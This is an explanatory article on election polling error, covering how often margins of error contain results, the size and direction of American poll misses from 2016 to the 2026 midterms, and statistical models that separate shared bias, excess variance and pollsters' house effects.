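In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared the leads in 10,443 polls of general elections for president, Senate, governor and House, from 1998 to 2025, with the certified results. He doubled the usual margin of error because he was measuring the lead. The certified result fell inside this doubled margin for about 77 percent of the polls, instead of the expected 95 percent. One poll in twenty missed the lead by more than about 13 points, compared with a theoretical margin of about 7.

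Very large misses are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If misses were normally distributed and 77 percent of them were under 7 points, one in twenty would be larger than 11.4 points, but one in twenty was actually larger than 13. This would be expected if the shared error were small in most races and large in a few.

Morris's coverage is higher than Kotak and Moore's at least partly because he measures error in the lead rather than in each candidate's share. Undecided voters who split evenly raise both candidates' shares but don't change the lead. His compilation also excludes primaries, where opinion moves faster. Both studies still suggest that a margin would have to be about twice the stated one to contain 95 percent of results, which agrees with the estimate by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues.

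### The size and direction of misses from 2016 to 2024

Coverage counts a miss of 8 points the same as a miss of 20, and it doesn't show which side the polls favoured. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* reports both the size and the direction of the misses. Its task force compared the certified result with the lead in every public poll that finished in the last two weeks of the campaign, which for 2024 meant 611 poll results from 95 contests. The table gives the average size of the miss in points and then the average lean, where a plus sign means that polls were too favourable to the Democrat.

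| Year | All contests | National presidential polls | State presidential polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 (+3.1) | 2.1 (+1.0) | 5.7 (+3.3) |
| 2020 | 5.3 (+4.6) | 4.1 (+3.7) | 4.8 (+4.0) |
| 2024 | 3.3 (+2.7) | 2.6 (+2.5) | 3.0 (+2.6) |

A perfect random sample of 800 people would miss the lead by 2.8 points on average. The 2024 polls missed by only about half a point more than that, while the 2016 and 2020 polls missed by nearly twice as much as chance would explain. The 2024 state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944.

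National presidential polls in 2024 missed by 2.6 points on average and leaned towards Kamala Harris by 2.5, so nearly all of them erred in her favour. They also agreed closely with one another. If sampling error had been the main problem, about half would have erred in Donald Trump's favour.

The direction of the polls' lean in one election has not reliably predicted its direction in the next. Polls overstated support for Republicans in the presidential races of 1948, 2000 and 2012, and for Democrats in 1964, 1980 and 1996. In the midterms, AAPOR found a lean of only 0.1 points towards Democrats in 2018 and 0.6 towards Republicans in 2022. Polls leaned towards Democrats in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. Such a run has few precedents, but Trump was on the ballot all three times, so it could end when he is not.

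### The November 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms the polls leaned towards Republicans, and by much more than in 2022. The final polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead on the generic ballot, which asks people which party they would support for the House of Representatives without naming candidates. The miss grew over the weeks of counting. Democrats led the national House vote by about 12 points on 5 November. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) gives provisional shares of 56.1 and 42.4 percent for 12 November, a lead of 13.7 points. By 2 December the lead was 14.2 points, more than 5 points above the final polls, according to Political Wire's *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026).

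Commentators disagreed about whether this was a failure. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail 'Great Night'* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that polls had predicted much of the Democratic wave and had misjudged its size in only a handful of Senate races. The same site's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes Marc Novicoff of *The Atlantic*, who thought the polls had significantly understated Democratic support. Rothschild's *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (2026) compares the final average of 8.9 with a projected result of 13 and calls the gap similar to that of 2020.

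The optimists were judging whether the polls had identified the winners, and the pessimists were judging the margin. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, an analysis for Pew Research Center, Keeter (2026) agrees with both, concluding that the polls had the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. He compared polling averages from three websites with unofficial counts in 27 races for senator and governor, and with an estimate of the House vote. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reports the figures from the first version of his analysis. Democrats beat their averages by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races, and the average gap was about 4 points. In Pennsylvania, however, the polls overstated Governor Josh Shapiro's lead by less than 3 points.

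Some of the state misses were much larger. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, set final averages against the count on the day after the vote:

| Race | Final polling average | Count on 4 November | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Texas, governor | Republican by 2.3 | Democrat by 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat by 8.6 | Democrat by 18.0 | 9.4 |
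| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat by 11.0 | Democrat by 19.6 | 8.6 |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican by 2.6 | Democrat by 4.4 | 7.0 |

How 2026 ranks against other years also depends on which polls are counted. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the gap between the national forecast and the result the largest in any presidential or midterm election this century. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, averaged the generic ballot with individual races for Senate, House and governor. Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, against a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998, which makes 2026 the fourth-worst year in his data, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Both rankings can be right, because in 2016 the national polls were good and the state polls were bad, whereas in 2026 the generic ballot missed by about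 5 points, more than the average race. Comparing only national figures therefore makes 2026 look far worse than 2016.

A few firms did well. AtlasIntel's final poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, and Morris's own had them ahead by 12. Rothschild notes that AtlasIntel itself published the ranking that put it first. With more than twenty firms spread around an average that was too low, one or two will usually land near the result.

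### Turnout in 2026

Kellner rules out sampling error as a major cause. A 5-point miss on the lead is an error of about 2.5 points on each party's share. Chance could produce that in a single poll, but not in an average of more than twenty. Pollsters then argued over whether Democratic-leaning people had been less willing to answer surveys, or whether the pollsters had reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote.

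Morris favours turnout as the explanation, based on the polls he conducts with Verasight. He weights all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match the actual result, a 1.5-point Trump win. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris in 2024 by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted, found that the 2026 electorate had backed her by about 5. Respondents' past votes therefore give no sign that Democrats were missing from his sample. The definite voters also favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the result.

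He then checked whether the Trump and Harris voters in his sample were representative. In his final poll, 9 percent of Trump's 2024 voters who were certain to vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7 percent in The Voter Poll. In both polls, 97 percent of Harris's voters backed Democrats. People who had not voted in 2024 backed Democrats by 70 to 22 percent in his poll and 71 to 25 percent in The Voter Poll.

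If each group behaved as the polls expected, the error must lie in the size of the groups, which the arithmetic makes plausible. Compared with an electorate that had backed Trump by 1.5 points, one that had backed Harris by 5.2 has about 3.4 points fewer former Trump voters and 3.4 points more former Harris voters. Because both groups were so loyal, that shift widens the Democratic lead by about 6 points, more than the polls' entire error. A pollster whose likely-voter model assumed an electorate like the last one would have missed much of the shift. Morris reports that the models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have been the most wrong.

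The evidence that samples were sound comes mainly from one pollster's own interviews, and the benchmark is another survey, in which people may misremember their past votes in the same way. Morris identified the best group of respondents after seeing the result. That group could be misleading in a year when many people who say they will definitely vote stay home. He acknowledges that checking recalled votes cannot detect every kind of nonresponse, such as reluctance to respond among Trump voters who had switched sides, although the rate of switching in his poll gives no sign of it.

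Keeter's observations support the same conclusion. Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys before the election, so a shortage of Democrats willing to respond is an unlikely cause. The same people were also more likely to vote. A pollster who weighted down an apparent excess of Democrats may have removed a sign of real enthusiasm along with the bias.

Kellner attributes the miss to particular groups of voters instead. A *New York Times* analysis of 25,000 voters had Democrats ahead by 41 points among people under 30, while the polls that published a figure for that group had them ahead by about 20. Among Black voters, the analysis had Democrats ahead by 80 points and the polls by about 65. He thinks young voters account for about half of the error and minority voters for the rest, though the two halves overlap because many young voters belong to minorities.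 His account is compatible with Morris's. If young people and Black voters who had supported Trump stayed at home in large numbers, those who did vote would lean further towards Democrats than polls of the whole group suggested.

The 2024 election offers a partial check, because the turnout error ran in the other direction. AAPOR found that most surveys had assumed an electorate much like that of 2020. Turnout then rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, which explained a moderate share of the polls' lean towards Harris. In both years, pollsters seem to have lost accuracy by assuming that the next electorate would resemble the last one.

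### Limits of comparing polls with results

People can change their minds after the last interview, and this shows up as polling error when polls are compared with the result. The effect is large for early polls, and probably explains much of the fall in coverage from 60 percent a week before the election to 40 percent a year before. It seems small in the last two weeks. AAPOR's average lean for national polls in 2024 was 2.5 points over the last two weeks, 2.3 in the last week and 2.5 in the last three days. If a late swing to Trump had caused the miss, the last polls should have been closer to the result.

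Undecided voters can account for some misses but not the largest. In the Texas Senate race, the final average was 49.1 percent for James Talarico and 46.5 for Ken Paxton, which left 4.4 percent for everyone else. If all of them had voted for Talarico, he would have won by 7.0 points, but he led the count by 12.1. In South Carolina, the same calculation gives the Democrat a lead of 4.0 points, close to the 4.4 in the count, so undecided voters could in principle have produced almost the whole miss, but only if nearly all of them chose the same side.

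The generic ballot also measures something slightly different from the national House vote. Some districts have only one major party on the ballot, and a Republican who lives in a district without a Republican candidate adds nothing to the party's total. The two figures can therefore differ even if the poll is perfect.

All these studies also rely on published polls, which are not a fair sample of the polls that firms could conduct. In 2024, 190 of the 291 state presidential results in AAPOR's data came from seven swing states, where the average miss was 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 in the other states. An average over all polls therefore understates the error in states that firms rarely poll. AAPOR also suspects that Republican firms tend to release numbers that favour their side. That habit made them look slightly more accurate in 2024, when other polls leaned towards Democrats, but would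 have the opposite effect in a year like 2026.

The most serious limitation is that the many polls cover few elections. Kotak and Moore's poll-level analysis accounts for the link between estimates from the same poll, but polls of the same contest also share an error, and the analysis covers only 14 contests. Morris's 10,443 polls come from only 14 national election years and a few contests in between, and errors often run in the same direction across a whole year.

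If polls of 800 people had no error except sampling and a shared lean of 2.7 points, AAPOR's average for 2024, about 88 percent of their intervals for the lead would contain the result. With the 5-point lean of the 2026 generic ballot, about 71 percent would, and with the lean in the Texas Senate race, fewer than one in four would. The sample size and stated margin are the same in all three cases, so coverage measured in a single year would mostly reflect that year's shared error.

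## Separating the error polls share from the error that differs between them

Coverage alone does not show whether polls of a race scatter too widely or share an error, and a single race can't show which is typical. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues therefore analysed hundreds of races together in a 2018 study.

"Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls" covers 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state elections for senator, governor and president between 1998 and 2014. It leaves out House races because few are polled, and those few are not representative. It uses two-party shares to set aside undecided voters and minor candidates. A poll with the Republican at 45 percent, the Democrat at 45 and 10 percent undecided counts as 50 for the Republican, and its error is the difference between that 50 and the Republican's two-party share of the vote.

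The typical miss in the table is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. The expected figures come from simulated simple random samples of the same sizes as the real polls.

| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Elections | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Typical miss, in points | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Typical miss expected from sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
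| Share of 95 percent intervals containing the result | 73% | 74% | 88% |

Sampling error alone would make about one in 80 Senate polls miss by more than 5 points, but misses that large were not unusual. Presidential polls were much more accurate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues guess that this is because turnout is easier to predict in presidential years and firms spend more on polls that attract more attention.

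Over the whole period the errors centred on zero, so the polls favoured neither party overall. The errors in individual races could still have been large, as long as some favoured Republicans and others favoured Democrats.

### Why extra scatter cannot explain the misses

A comparison with simulated polls shows that shared error must be part of the explanation. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls of each race and measured how far the average was from the result. They did the same with two sets of simulated polls that had no shared error, one using ordinary random samples and the other using samples half as large. Halving the sample doubles the variance, so the second set represents unbiased polls that are much noisier than their margins of error imply. The real averages were still further from the results than the simulated ones, particularly in races for senator and governor.

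A Senate poll with doubled variance has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Senate races in the data had about seven polls on average, so if the polls' errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 1.1 points. Real Senate averages missed by about twice that. Extra variance could explain the errors of individual polls, but to explain the errors of the averages it would have to be so large that the polls would disagree with one another more than they do.

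### The model

To measure the two components, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model to all the polls for each type of office. Let yᵢ be the Republican's share in poll i, nᵢ the number of respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, tᵢ the time between the poll and the election, and v the Republican's share of the vote. Then

yᵢ ~ Normal(pᵢ, σᵢ²)

logit(pᵢ) = logit(v) + α + βtᵢ

σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²

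In the first line, the poll's figure is a draw from a normal distribution with mean pᵢ and variance σᵢ². In the second, pᵢ is the result plus an error common to all polls of the race, which can grow or shrink steadily as the election approaches. In the third, σᵢ² is the variance of a simple random sample plus an extra amount, τ². Each race has its own α, β and τ. In the simpler equation yᵢ = p + b + dᵢ + eᵢ, the shared error b corresponds to α + βtᵢ, and τ² is the variance of the deviations dᵢ.

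The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). This scale keeps pᵢ between 0 and 100 percent however large the bias. An α of 0.2 moves a candidate from 50 percent to 55, but from 70 percent only to 74.

Most races have too few polls for this to work one race at a time. Even the average of several perfect random samples differs a little from the result, so treating that difference as shared error would show bias where none exists. In an earlier draft, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tried the simple method on races with at least four polls. It gave an average bias of 0.5 points for simulated random samples, whose true bias is zero.

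Their solution was to treat the α of each race as a draw from a common distribution and to estimate that distribution from all the races. The estimate for a race with few polls then moves towards the average of the others. Leaving out the time trend, and assuming that shared errors average zero across races, the estimate is

estimated shared error = average miss × var(b)/(var(b) + s²/k)

where k is the number of polls and s is the standard deviation of the scatter between them. Suppose that shared errors have a standard deviation of 2.6 points across races, that s is 2.8, and that the polls of some race are 4 points too high on average. With two polls, the estimate is 2.5 points, because chance could easily have produced part of the miss. With twenty polls, it is 3.8.

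Before the model was used on real polls, it was tested on simulated random samples with the same election results, dates and sample sizes as the real data. It slightly overestimated both kinds of error, putting the shared error at about 0.2 points instead of zero and the scatter at about 2.1 points instead of 2.0.

### The estimates

| In points | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
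| Average size of the shared error | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| The same, extrapolated to election day | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Scatter between polls (standard deviation) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Scatter expected from sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Because variances add, squaring these figures lets us divide the average squared error among its sources. For Senate polls, sampling accounts for about 29 percent, excess scatter for 28 percent and shared error for 43 percent. In the same order, the percentages are 29, 19 and 52 for governors' races and 64, 13 and 23 for presidential polls. These percentages are approximate because the published figures are rounded and the estimates of scatter are averages over races rather than polls.

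State presidential polls from 1998 to 2014 scattered by 2.2 points, slightly more than the 2.0 that chance predicts. Half of that gap could come from the method, which gave 2.1 for simulated polls that varied only because of sampling. The real polls behaved almost like simple random samples centred on a slightly wrong value.

This finding is less secure than the one about shared error. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. The main prior for the excess variance allows values near zero. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tried another common prior, which rules out values near zero, the estimated scatter of presidential polls rose to 2.9 points. That would raise the excess part from about 0.9 points to about 2.1. The estimated shared error hardly changed, falling from 1.2 points to 1.1. The researchers had good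 reason to prefer the first prior, since the excess might be close to zero. But the estimate's dependence on the prior shows that eight or so polls per race are too few to measure the excess precisely.

Weighting may explain most of the excess scatter in Senate and governor polls. The recommendation to raise standard errors by 30 percent came from 21 ABC, CBS and Gallup surveys from 2012 for which complete weights were available. If state polls had similar weights, Senate polls would scatter by about 2.6 points and governor polls by about 2.7, even if every firm used the same procedure. The estimates are 2.8 and 2.7, so the excess scatter is weak evidence that firms' procedures produce different figures. For presidential polls, the same calculation predicts 2.6 points, more than the main estimate of 2.2, so either their weights were more even or something made their figures more alike.

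### Where the shared error comes from

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest three causes of the shared error, though they could not observe them because they had only polls and election results. The same groups are hard for all firms to reach, and firms use similar rules to predict who will vote, so unexpected turnout affects all of them. Firms also correct for nonresponse in similar ways, so they make similar mistakes. Respondents may also misreport their intentions, for example because they are embarrassed to support a polarizing candidate.

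The errors that polls of one race share are correlated with those in other races in the same state. The correlation was 0.50 for president and senator, 0.45 for governor and senator, and 0.39 for president and governor, leaving out Utah in 2004, an extreme case with only two polls for each race. If one party's supporters turn out in unexpected numbers and vote for the whole ticket, the polls for every office in the state will err in the same direction. Embarrassment about one candidate would affect only that candidate's race. But at a correlation of 0.5, the error in one race accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other, so causes specific to a race could account for much of the rest.

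The size of the shared error showed no consistent trend between 1998 and 2014, although response rates fell steeply over those years. This may be because weighting corrects the worst effects of falling response rates but does little about uncertainty over turnout. The data end before the large polling errors of 2016 and 2020.

### What counts as bias depends on the model

The equations above have no term for the polling firm, so a firm's persistent lean counts as variance. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues say that adding more causes to the formula for pᵢ raises estimates of bias and lowers estimates of variance.

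*Survey Statistics*, the post on Gelman's blog, called this remark confusing and asked readers to explain it. The study defines a race's bias as the average difference between pᵢ and the result over all the race's polls. Accounting for firms should not change that average, so it is unclear how it could increase the bias. With help from a reader's comment, the blogger tentatively concluded that the study used "bias" in several senses and that the remark is true of only some of them.

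Suppose the Republican gets exactly 50 percent, and two firms each conduct many polls of the race. One firm's polls centre on 53 percent and the other's on 49. A model without a term for firms has one centre, 51, so the shared error is 1 point. Each firm lies 2 points from that centre, which adds 4 to the variance. A model with a term for firms gives the first firm a bias of 3 points and the second a bias of −1, leaving no variance beyond sampling. The average squared bias of a poll rises from 1 to 5, and the variance falls by 4. Both models give an average bias of 1 point for the race, and in both the average squared bias and the variance beyond sampling add up to 5.

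The estimates of 2.1, 2.3 and 1.2 points are averages over each race's polls, so adding firms to the model should change them little. However, they depend on which firms chose to poll. If the first firm had conducted nine of every ten polls, the average would be 52.6 percent, and the shared error would be 2.6 points instead of 1, even if neither firm changed its methods.

Analysts can also divide up the shared error. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, extended the model to estimate the error due to undecided voters and the leans of some firms. They used 1,905 polls from the last 35 days of 129 state presidential races between 2004 and 2016. Using two-party shares assumes that undecided voters split in the same proportions as everyone else. If a poll has the Democrat at 48 percent, the Republican at 47 and 5 percent undecided, the Democrat's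 two-party share is 50.5 percent. But if two thirds of the undecided voters choose the Republican, the Democrat gets 49.7 percent. A poll that measured opinion perfectly would miss the result by almost a point, and so would every other poll taken that week.

In the final week of the 2016 campaign, 5.1 percent of respondents in national polls were undecided, compared with 3.5 percent in 2012, 3.9 in 2008 and 2.7 in 2004. Bon and colleagues found that polls were considerably more biased in 2016 than in the earlier elections, and that undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase. In the original model, all of that bias would appear as shared error.

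### Allowing for changes in opinion

The time trend raises a similar problem. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues treat all of α + βt as polling error, but Tierney and Volfovsky point out that the same equations are equally consistent with α being the only error and βt being a real change in opinion as the election approaches.

A straight line is also a crude description of opinion during a campaign. In their own model, Tierney and Volfovsky let opinion move in any direction from day to day. If θₜ is the Republican's true support t days before the election, then

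yᵢ ~ Normal(θₜ + α, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²)

θₜ₊₁ ~ Normal(θₜ, γ²)

θ₀ = v

where pᵢ is θₜ + α. The second line is a random walk, in which each day's opinion equals that of the neighbouring day plus a random step, and γ is the typical size of the step. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, because nobody sees θ directly and each value depends only on the one next to it. In most applications the hidden quantity never comes into view. Here the election reveals it once, on the last day, and the analysis works backwards from there.

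The estimate of α is then a weighted average of the polls' misses, and each poll's weight depends on how old it is and how fast opinion moves. Suppose τ is 1.5 points, and consider each poll separately, with samples large enough that sampling error is negligible. If opinion typically moves 0.2 points a day, a poll taken 100 days before the election has 37 percent of the weight of one taken the day before. If opinion moves 0.5 points a day, the older poll has only 9 percent. Early polls are therefore good evidence about polling error when opinion is stable but nearly useless when it is volatile.

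Tierney and Volfovsky compared three models on state polls of presidential races from 2004 to 2020 and Senate races from 1992 to 2020. The first assumed that opinion does not change, the second was the straight-line model of 2018, and the third was their own. They fitted each model 60 times, starting with polls from the final day and adding older ones until they covered the last 100 days. An estimate of polling error on election day should not depend much on how many old polls the analyst includes.

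Pennsylvania in 2008 shows how a poor assumption about changes in opinion can distort the estimate of shared error. Many early polls there were good for the Republican, John McCain, and opinion swung widely during the campaign. As the early polls were added to the data, the model with constant opinion indicated that polls had overstated McCain's support. The straight-line model indicated that they had overstated the Democrat's, because its line for McCain fell so steeply to fit the early polls that by election day it was below his actual result. The random-walk model's estimate stayed about the same throughout.

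Florida in 2016 is a milder case. Opinion moved towards Trump late in the campaign, and the last polls were fairly accurate. With ten days of polls, none of the three models gave clear evidence of a bias. With older polls added, the two simpler models produced increasingly confident estimates that polls had overstated Hillary Clinton's support, because they could not represent a late swing well.

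Across all the presidential contests, the direction of the estimated error depended on the choice of window in 30 percent of cases (67 of 221) with the straight-line model and in 17 percent with the random walk. Even with the new model, it is unclear which side the polls favoured in about one contest in six.

The straight-line model's estimates of shared error were about 10 percent more extreme for presidential races and 25 percent more extreme for Senate races. Adjusting the 2018 averages in the same proportions would reduce the shared error from 1.2 points to about 1.1 for presidential polls and from 2.1 to about 1.7 for Senate polls, which is still large enough to matter. The change in excess scatter is more important, because the straight-line model gave values two to three times as large for presidential polls. If the same ratio applied to the 2018 estimate, the excess would be less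 than half a point, much smaller than a sampling error of 2 points. Much of the apparent disagreement between presidential polls would then come from measuring opinion on different days.

Tierney and Volfovsky found no consistent lean towards either party over the full set of contests, but polls overstated Democrats by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

Their random walk treats any gradual movement in the polls as a change in opinion, including movement caused by changes in who answers. If supporters of one candidate stopped taking surveys after a bad debate and started again in the last week, every firm's figures would dip and recover although nobody had changed their mind, and the model would record two swings in opinion and no polling error. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that this happens. Gelman,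 Goel, Rivers and Rothschild found that in the 2012 presidential campaign the mix of people who answered surveys varied more than voting intentions did. Tierney and Volfovsky's results therefore probably understate the polls' error during the campaign, though this problem affects their election-day estimate less.

### German polls

The results so far come from American races between two main candidates. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, adapted the model to Germany, where several parties compete for seats in the Bundestag. They used 5,240 polls of the eight elections from 1994 to 2021. They replaced the straight line with flexible curves for each party because the polls cover each whole parliamentary term.

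They made two other changes that affect the split between bias and variance. They gave each polling firm its own lean for each party, so these leans no longer count as variance. They also let the variance fall below that of a simple random sample. The American model can only add to the sampling variance, so it cannot be used to detect polls that agree too closely.

| Party | Average shared error on election day, in points | Variance as a multiple of a simple random sample's |
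|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Social Democrats | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Greens | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Free Democrats | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| The Left | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Others | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The shared error averaged about 1.5 points per party. The variance averaged 2.3 times what simple random sampling predicts, which makes the standard error about 1.5 times as large. Every party's variance exceeded that prediction, although the model allowed for lower values. Ordinary survey design explains part of the excess. Selb and colleagues cite work on a 2008 German social survey in which interviewing people in geographical clusters multiplied the variance of voting intentions by 1.4 to 2.0, depending on the party.

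The worst miss came in 2005, when every firm greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats. Because the party's average error of 3.2 points covers only eight elections, that year probably has a large influence on it. The smaller parties had smaller errors in points, but not in proportion to their size. The average error was 1.3 points for both the Free Democrats and the Social Democrats, but it averaged 14 percent of the Free Democrats' vote and 5 percent of the Social Democrats' vote.

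The nine firms' leans were generally small compared with the errors they shared. The leans did not match the firms' reputations for closeness to particular parties, and telephone and online polls did not differ clearly. Selb and colleagues conclude that polling firms tend to err together, either because they use similar methods or because they adjust their figures towards one another's. So in Germany, as in the United States, switching from one firm's polls to another's would have avoided little of the error.

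### Smaller but more uniform errors

Chen and colleagues applied the American model to US Senate elections to find out why polls fail in some elections and not others. Investigations of polling failures usually compare firms within one election, but Chen and colleagues cite an analysis by Tudor and Wall of more than 20,000 polls from 400 national elections, in which accuracy varied mostly between elections. The published version covers 6,375 polls of 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022, according to Chen's *Replication Data for: Electoral predictors of polling errors* (2025), and finds that errors have become smaller but more uniform.

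According to the 2023 preprint, the estimated shared errors varied widely from state to state in the 1990s, and many races had a large error of their own. From the early 2000s the shared errors became more similar in size and direction, and polls of the same race also differed less from one another. Between 2014 and 2020 most polls were moderately biased against Republican candidates. This pattern disappeared in 2022, possibly because several new firms with Republican leanings overestimated Republican support and offset the usual error.

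Smaller polling errors can be worse than larger ones when the polls share them. If the polls in each of 30 Senate races have an independent error of about 3 points, the errors largely cancel and average about half a point. If the polls in every race instead lean 2 points the same way, the individual polls are more accurate, but the errors average 2 points. The first set of polls would be more useful for predicting which party will control the Senate. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues make the same point about the 2016 presidential election. *The New York Times* gave Clinton an 85 percent chance of winning on the day before the vote. Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but he did so in nearly all the key swing states.

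Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the trend. Firms may have adopted better and more similar methods, they may have adjusted their results towards other firms' polls, or the contests themselves may have become more similar as state elections followed national politics. The first two would also reduce the scatter between polls, and the model can't separate their effects.

They were better able to rule out popular theories of the shared error than to find its causes. They found little evidence that polls overestimate women or minority candidates. Polls did overestimate frontrunners and incumbents, but only until 2004. In recent years, polls have slightly underestimated Republicans in states that score poorly on an index of democratic practice. Chen and Körtner separately studied the 2018 and 2020 Senate races and found no sign that polls underestimated candidates endorsed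 by Trump more than other Republicans. Poll results varied slightly less in states with higher turnout and more campaign spending, but the relationship is weak and noisy.

Predicting the next shared error from past ones may be impossible in principle. *Political Predictors of Polling Errors*, the German Research Foundation's final report on the project behind the German and Senate studies, says the main difficulty is that pollsters change their methods after each failure. A firm that underestimated Republicans in one election will try to correct for it in the next, so a cause that researchers find in old polls may no longer affect new ones.

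## Firms that lean in persistent directions

Most polls are never checked against an election result. Nobody counts how many people approve of a president, and a voting poll may go unchecked for months. Without a result, analysts can only compare firms with one another, and some firms lean the same way in poll after poll. A firm's persistent lean relative to other firms is its house effect. In the equation yᵢ = p + b + dᵢ + eᵢ, it is the part of dᵢ that recurs whenever the same firm polls.

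### Estimating a house effect

In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman studied 66 national polls that five organisations published between mid-June 2004 and the Australian federal election that October. The polls' estimates of the governing conservative Coalition's share of the two-party vote, which divides minor-party votes between the two main sides, ranged from 42 to 54 percent. Actual results varied less than that across all 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41 percent of the variation among the polls.

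Opinion also moves, and firms poll on different days, so Jackman estimated both at once. Let θₜ be the Coalition's true support on day t, δⱼ the bias of firm j, and sᵢ the sampling standard error of poll i. Then

yᵢ ~ Normal(θₜ + δⱼ, sᵢ²)

θₜ ~ Normal(θₜ₋₁, ω²)

The second line is the same kind of random walk that Tierney and Volfovsky used later, with ω as the typical daily step. Polls enter the model only through the sum θₜ + δⱼ. If an analyst adds 3 points to θ on every day and subtracts 3 from every δ, the sums stay the same and the model fits the polls equally well. The polls therefore determine the differences between the firms' δ values but not the value of any one δ. Jackman writes that without an outside anchor the model "unravels", and he fixed θ on election day at the Coalition's actual result of 52.74 percent.

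The table gives his estimates, with plus signs for firms too favourable to the Coalition. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The last column subtracts the five firms' average lean of −2.9 to show each firm's lean relative to that average, which an analyst could have estimated before the vote.

| Organisation | Interviews | Lean against the result | Lean against the five-firm average |
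|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | telephone | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| ACNielsen | telephone | −1.1 | +1.8 |
| Newspoll | telephone | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Roy Morgan | mostly face to face | −4.9 | −2.0 |
| ANU/ninemsn | internet, self-selected | −5.7 | −2.8 |

Galaxy was almost exactly right, although before the election it would have looked like the most biased of the five firms, and Newspoll would have looked neutral. The Coalition won comfortably, but an average corrected on the assumption that the firms' leans cancel out would have put it just under 50 percent.

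### Choosing an anchor before the vote

*Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling* (2008) deals with the same obstacle by comparing two firms' polls on days when both reported. The paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot show whether either firm is biased, because if firm A leans towards Barack Obama relative to firm B, then B leans towards John McCain relative to A.

Forecasters have to make some assumption about firms' leans before an election, and *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) reviews the options. A firm's lean is hard to work out from its methods because firms often keep them secret. Jackman's anchor is available only after the election. Many forecasters assume that the leans of all firms average zero, or some other fixed value, but this fails when the whole industry errs in one direction. The 2024 study instead uses each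 firm's past record, although firms change their methods between elections. This required matching more than 1,500 spellings of pollsters' names to what the researchers judged to be 481 organisations.

One estimate of a firm's lean is its average past error on the lead, but that average includes sampling error and error shared across the industry. For a firm with one earlier poll of 800 people, sampling error alone gives the average a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Because of the shared error, a firm that polled only the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 would look biased towards Democrats even if it were typical of the industry, and correcting for that in 2026 would have moved its polls further from the result. New firms have no past record to use, and the same problem arises with new parties. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia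 Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2016) deals with this problem in Spain, where two parties with no seats in the previous parliament won more than 30 percent of the seats in 2015.

Some recent models still assume that house effects centre on zero, but they limit the harm if that assumption is wrong. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* draws house effects from a normal distribution centred on zero and includes a separate term for an error common to the whole election. That term can't show which way the polls are wrong, but it keeps the forecast from understating its uncertainty.

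House effects have usually been small compared with the error that firms share. Bon and colleagues estimated them for 39 firms with at least eight polls each. In American state presidential races from 2004 to 2016, house effects shifted a race's polls by an average of 0.3 points, while bias from all sources averaged 1.7 points. In 2016 the figures were 0.2 and 2.6. Individual firms may lean by much more than this, because opposite leans can cancel within a race and the model pulls its estimates towards zero.

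### Republican-aligned firms and Trump's approval

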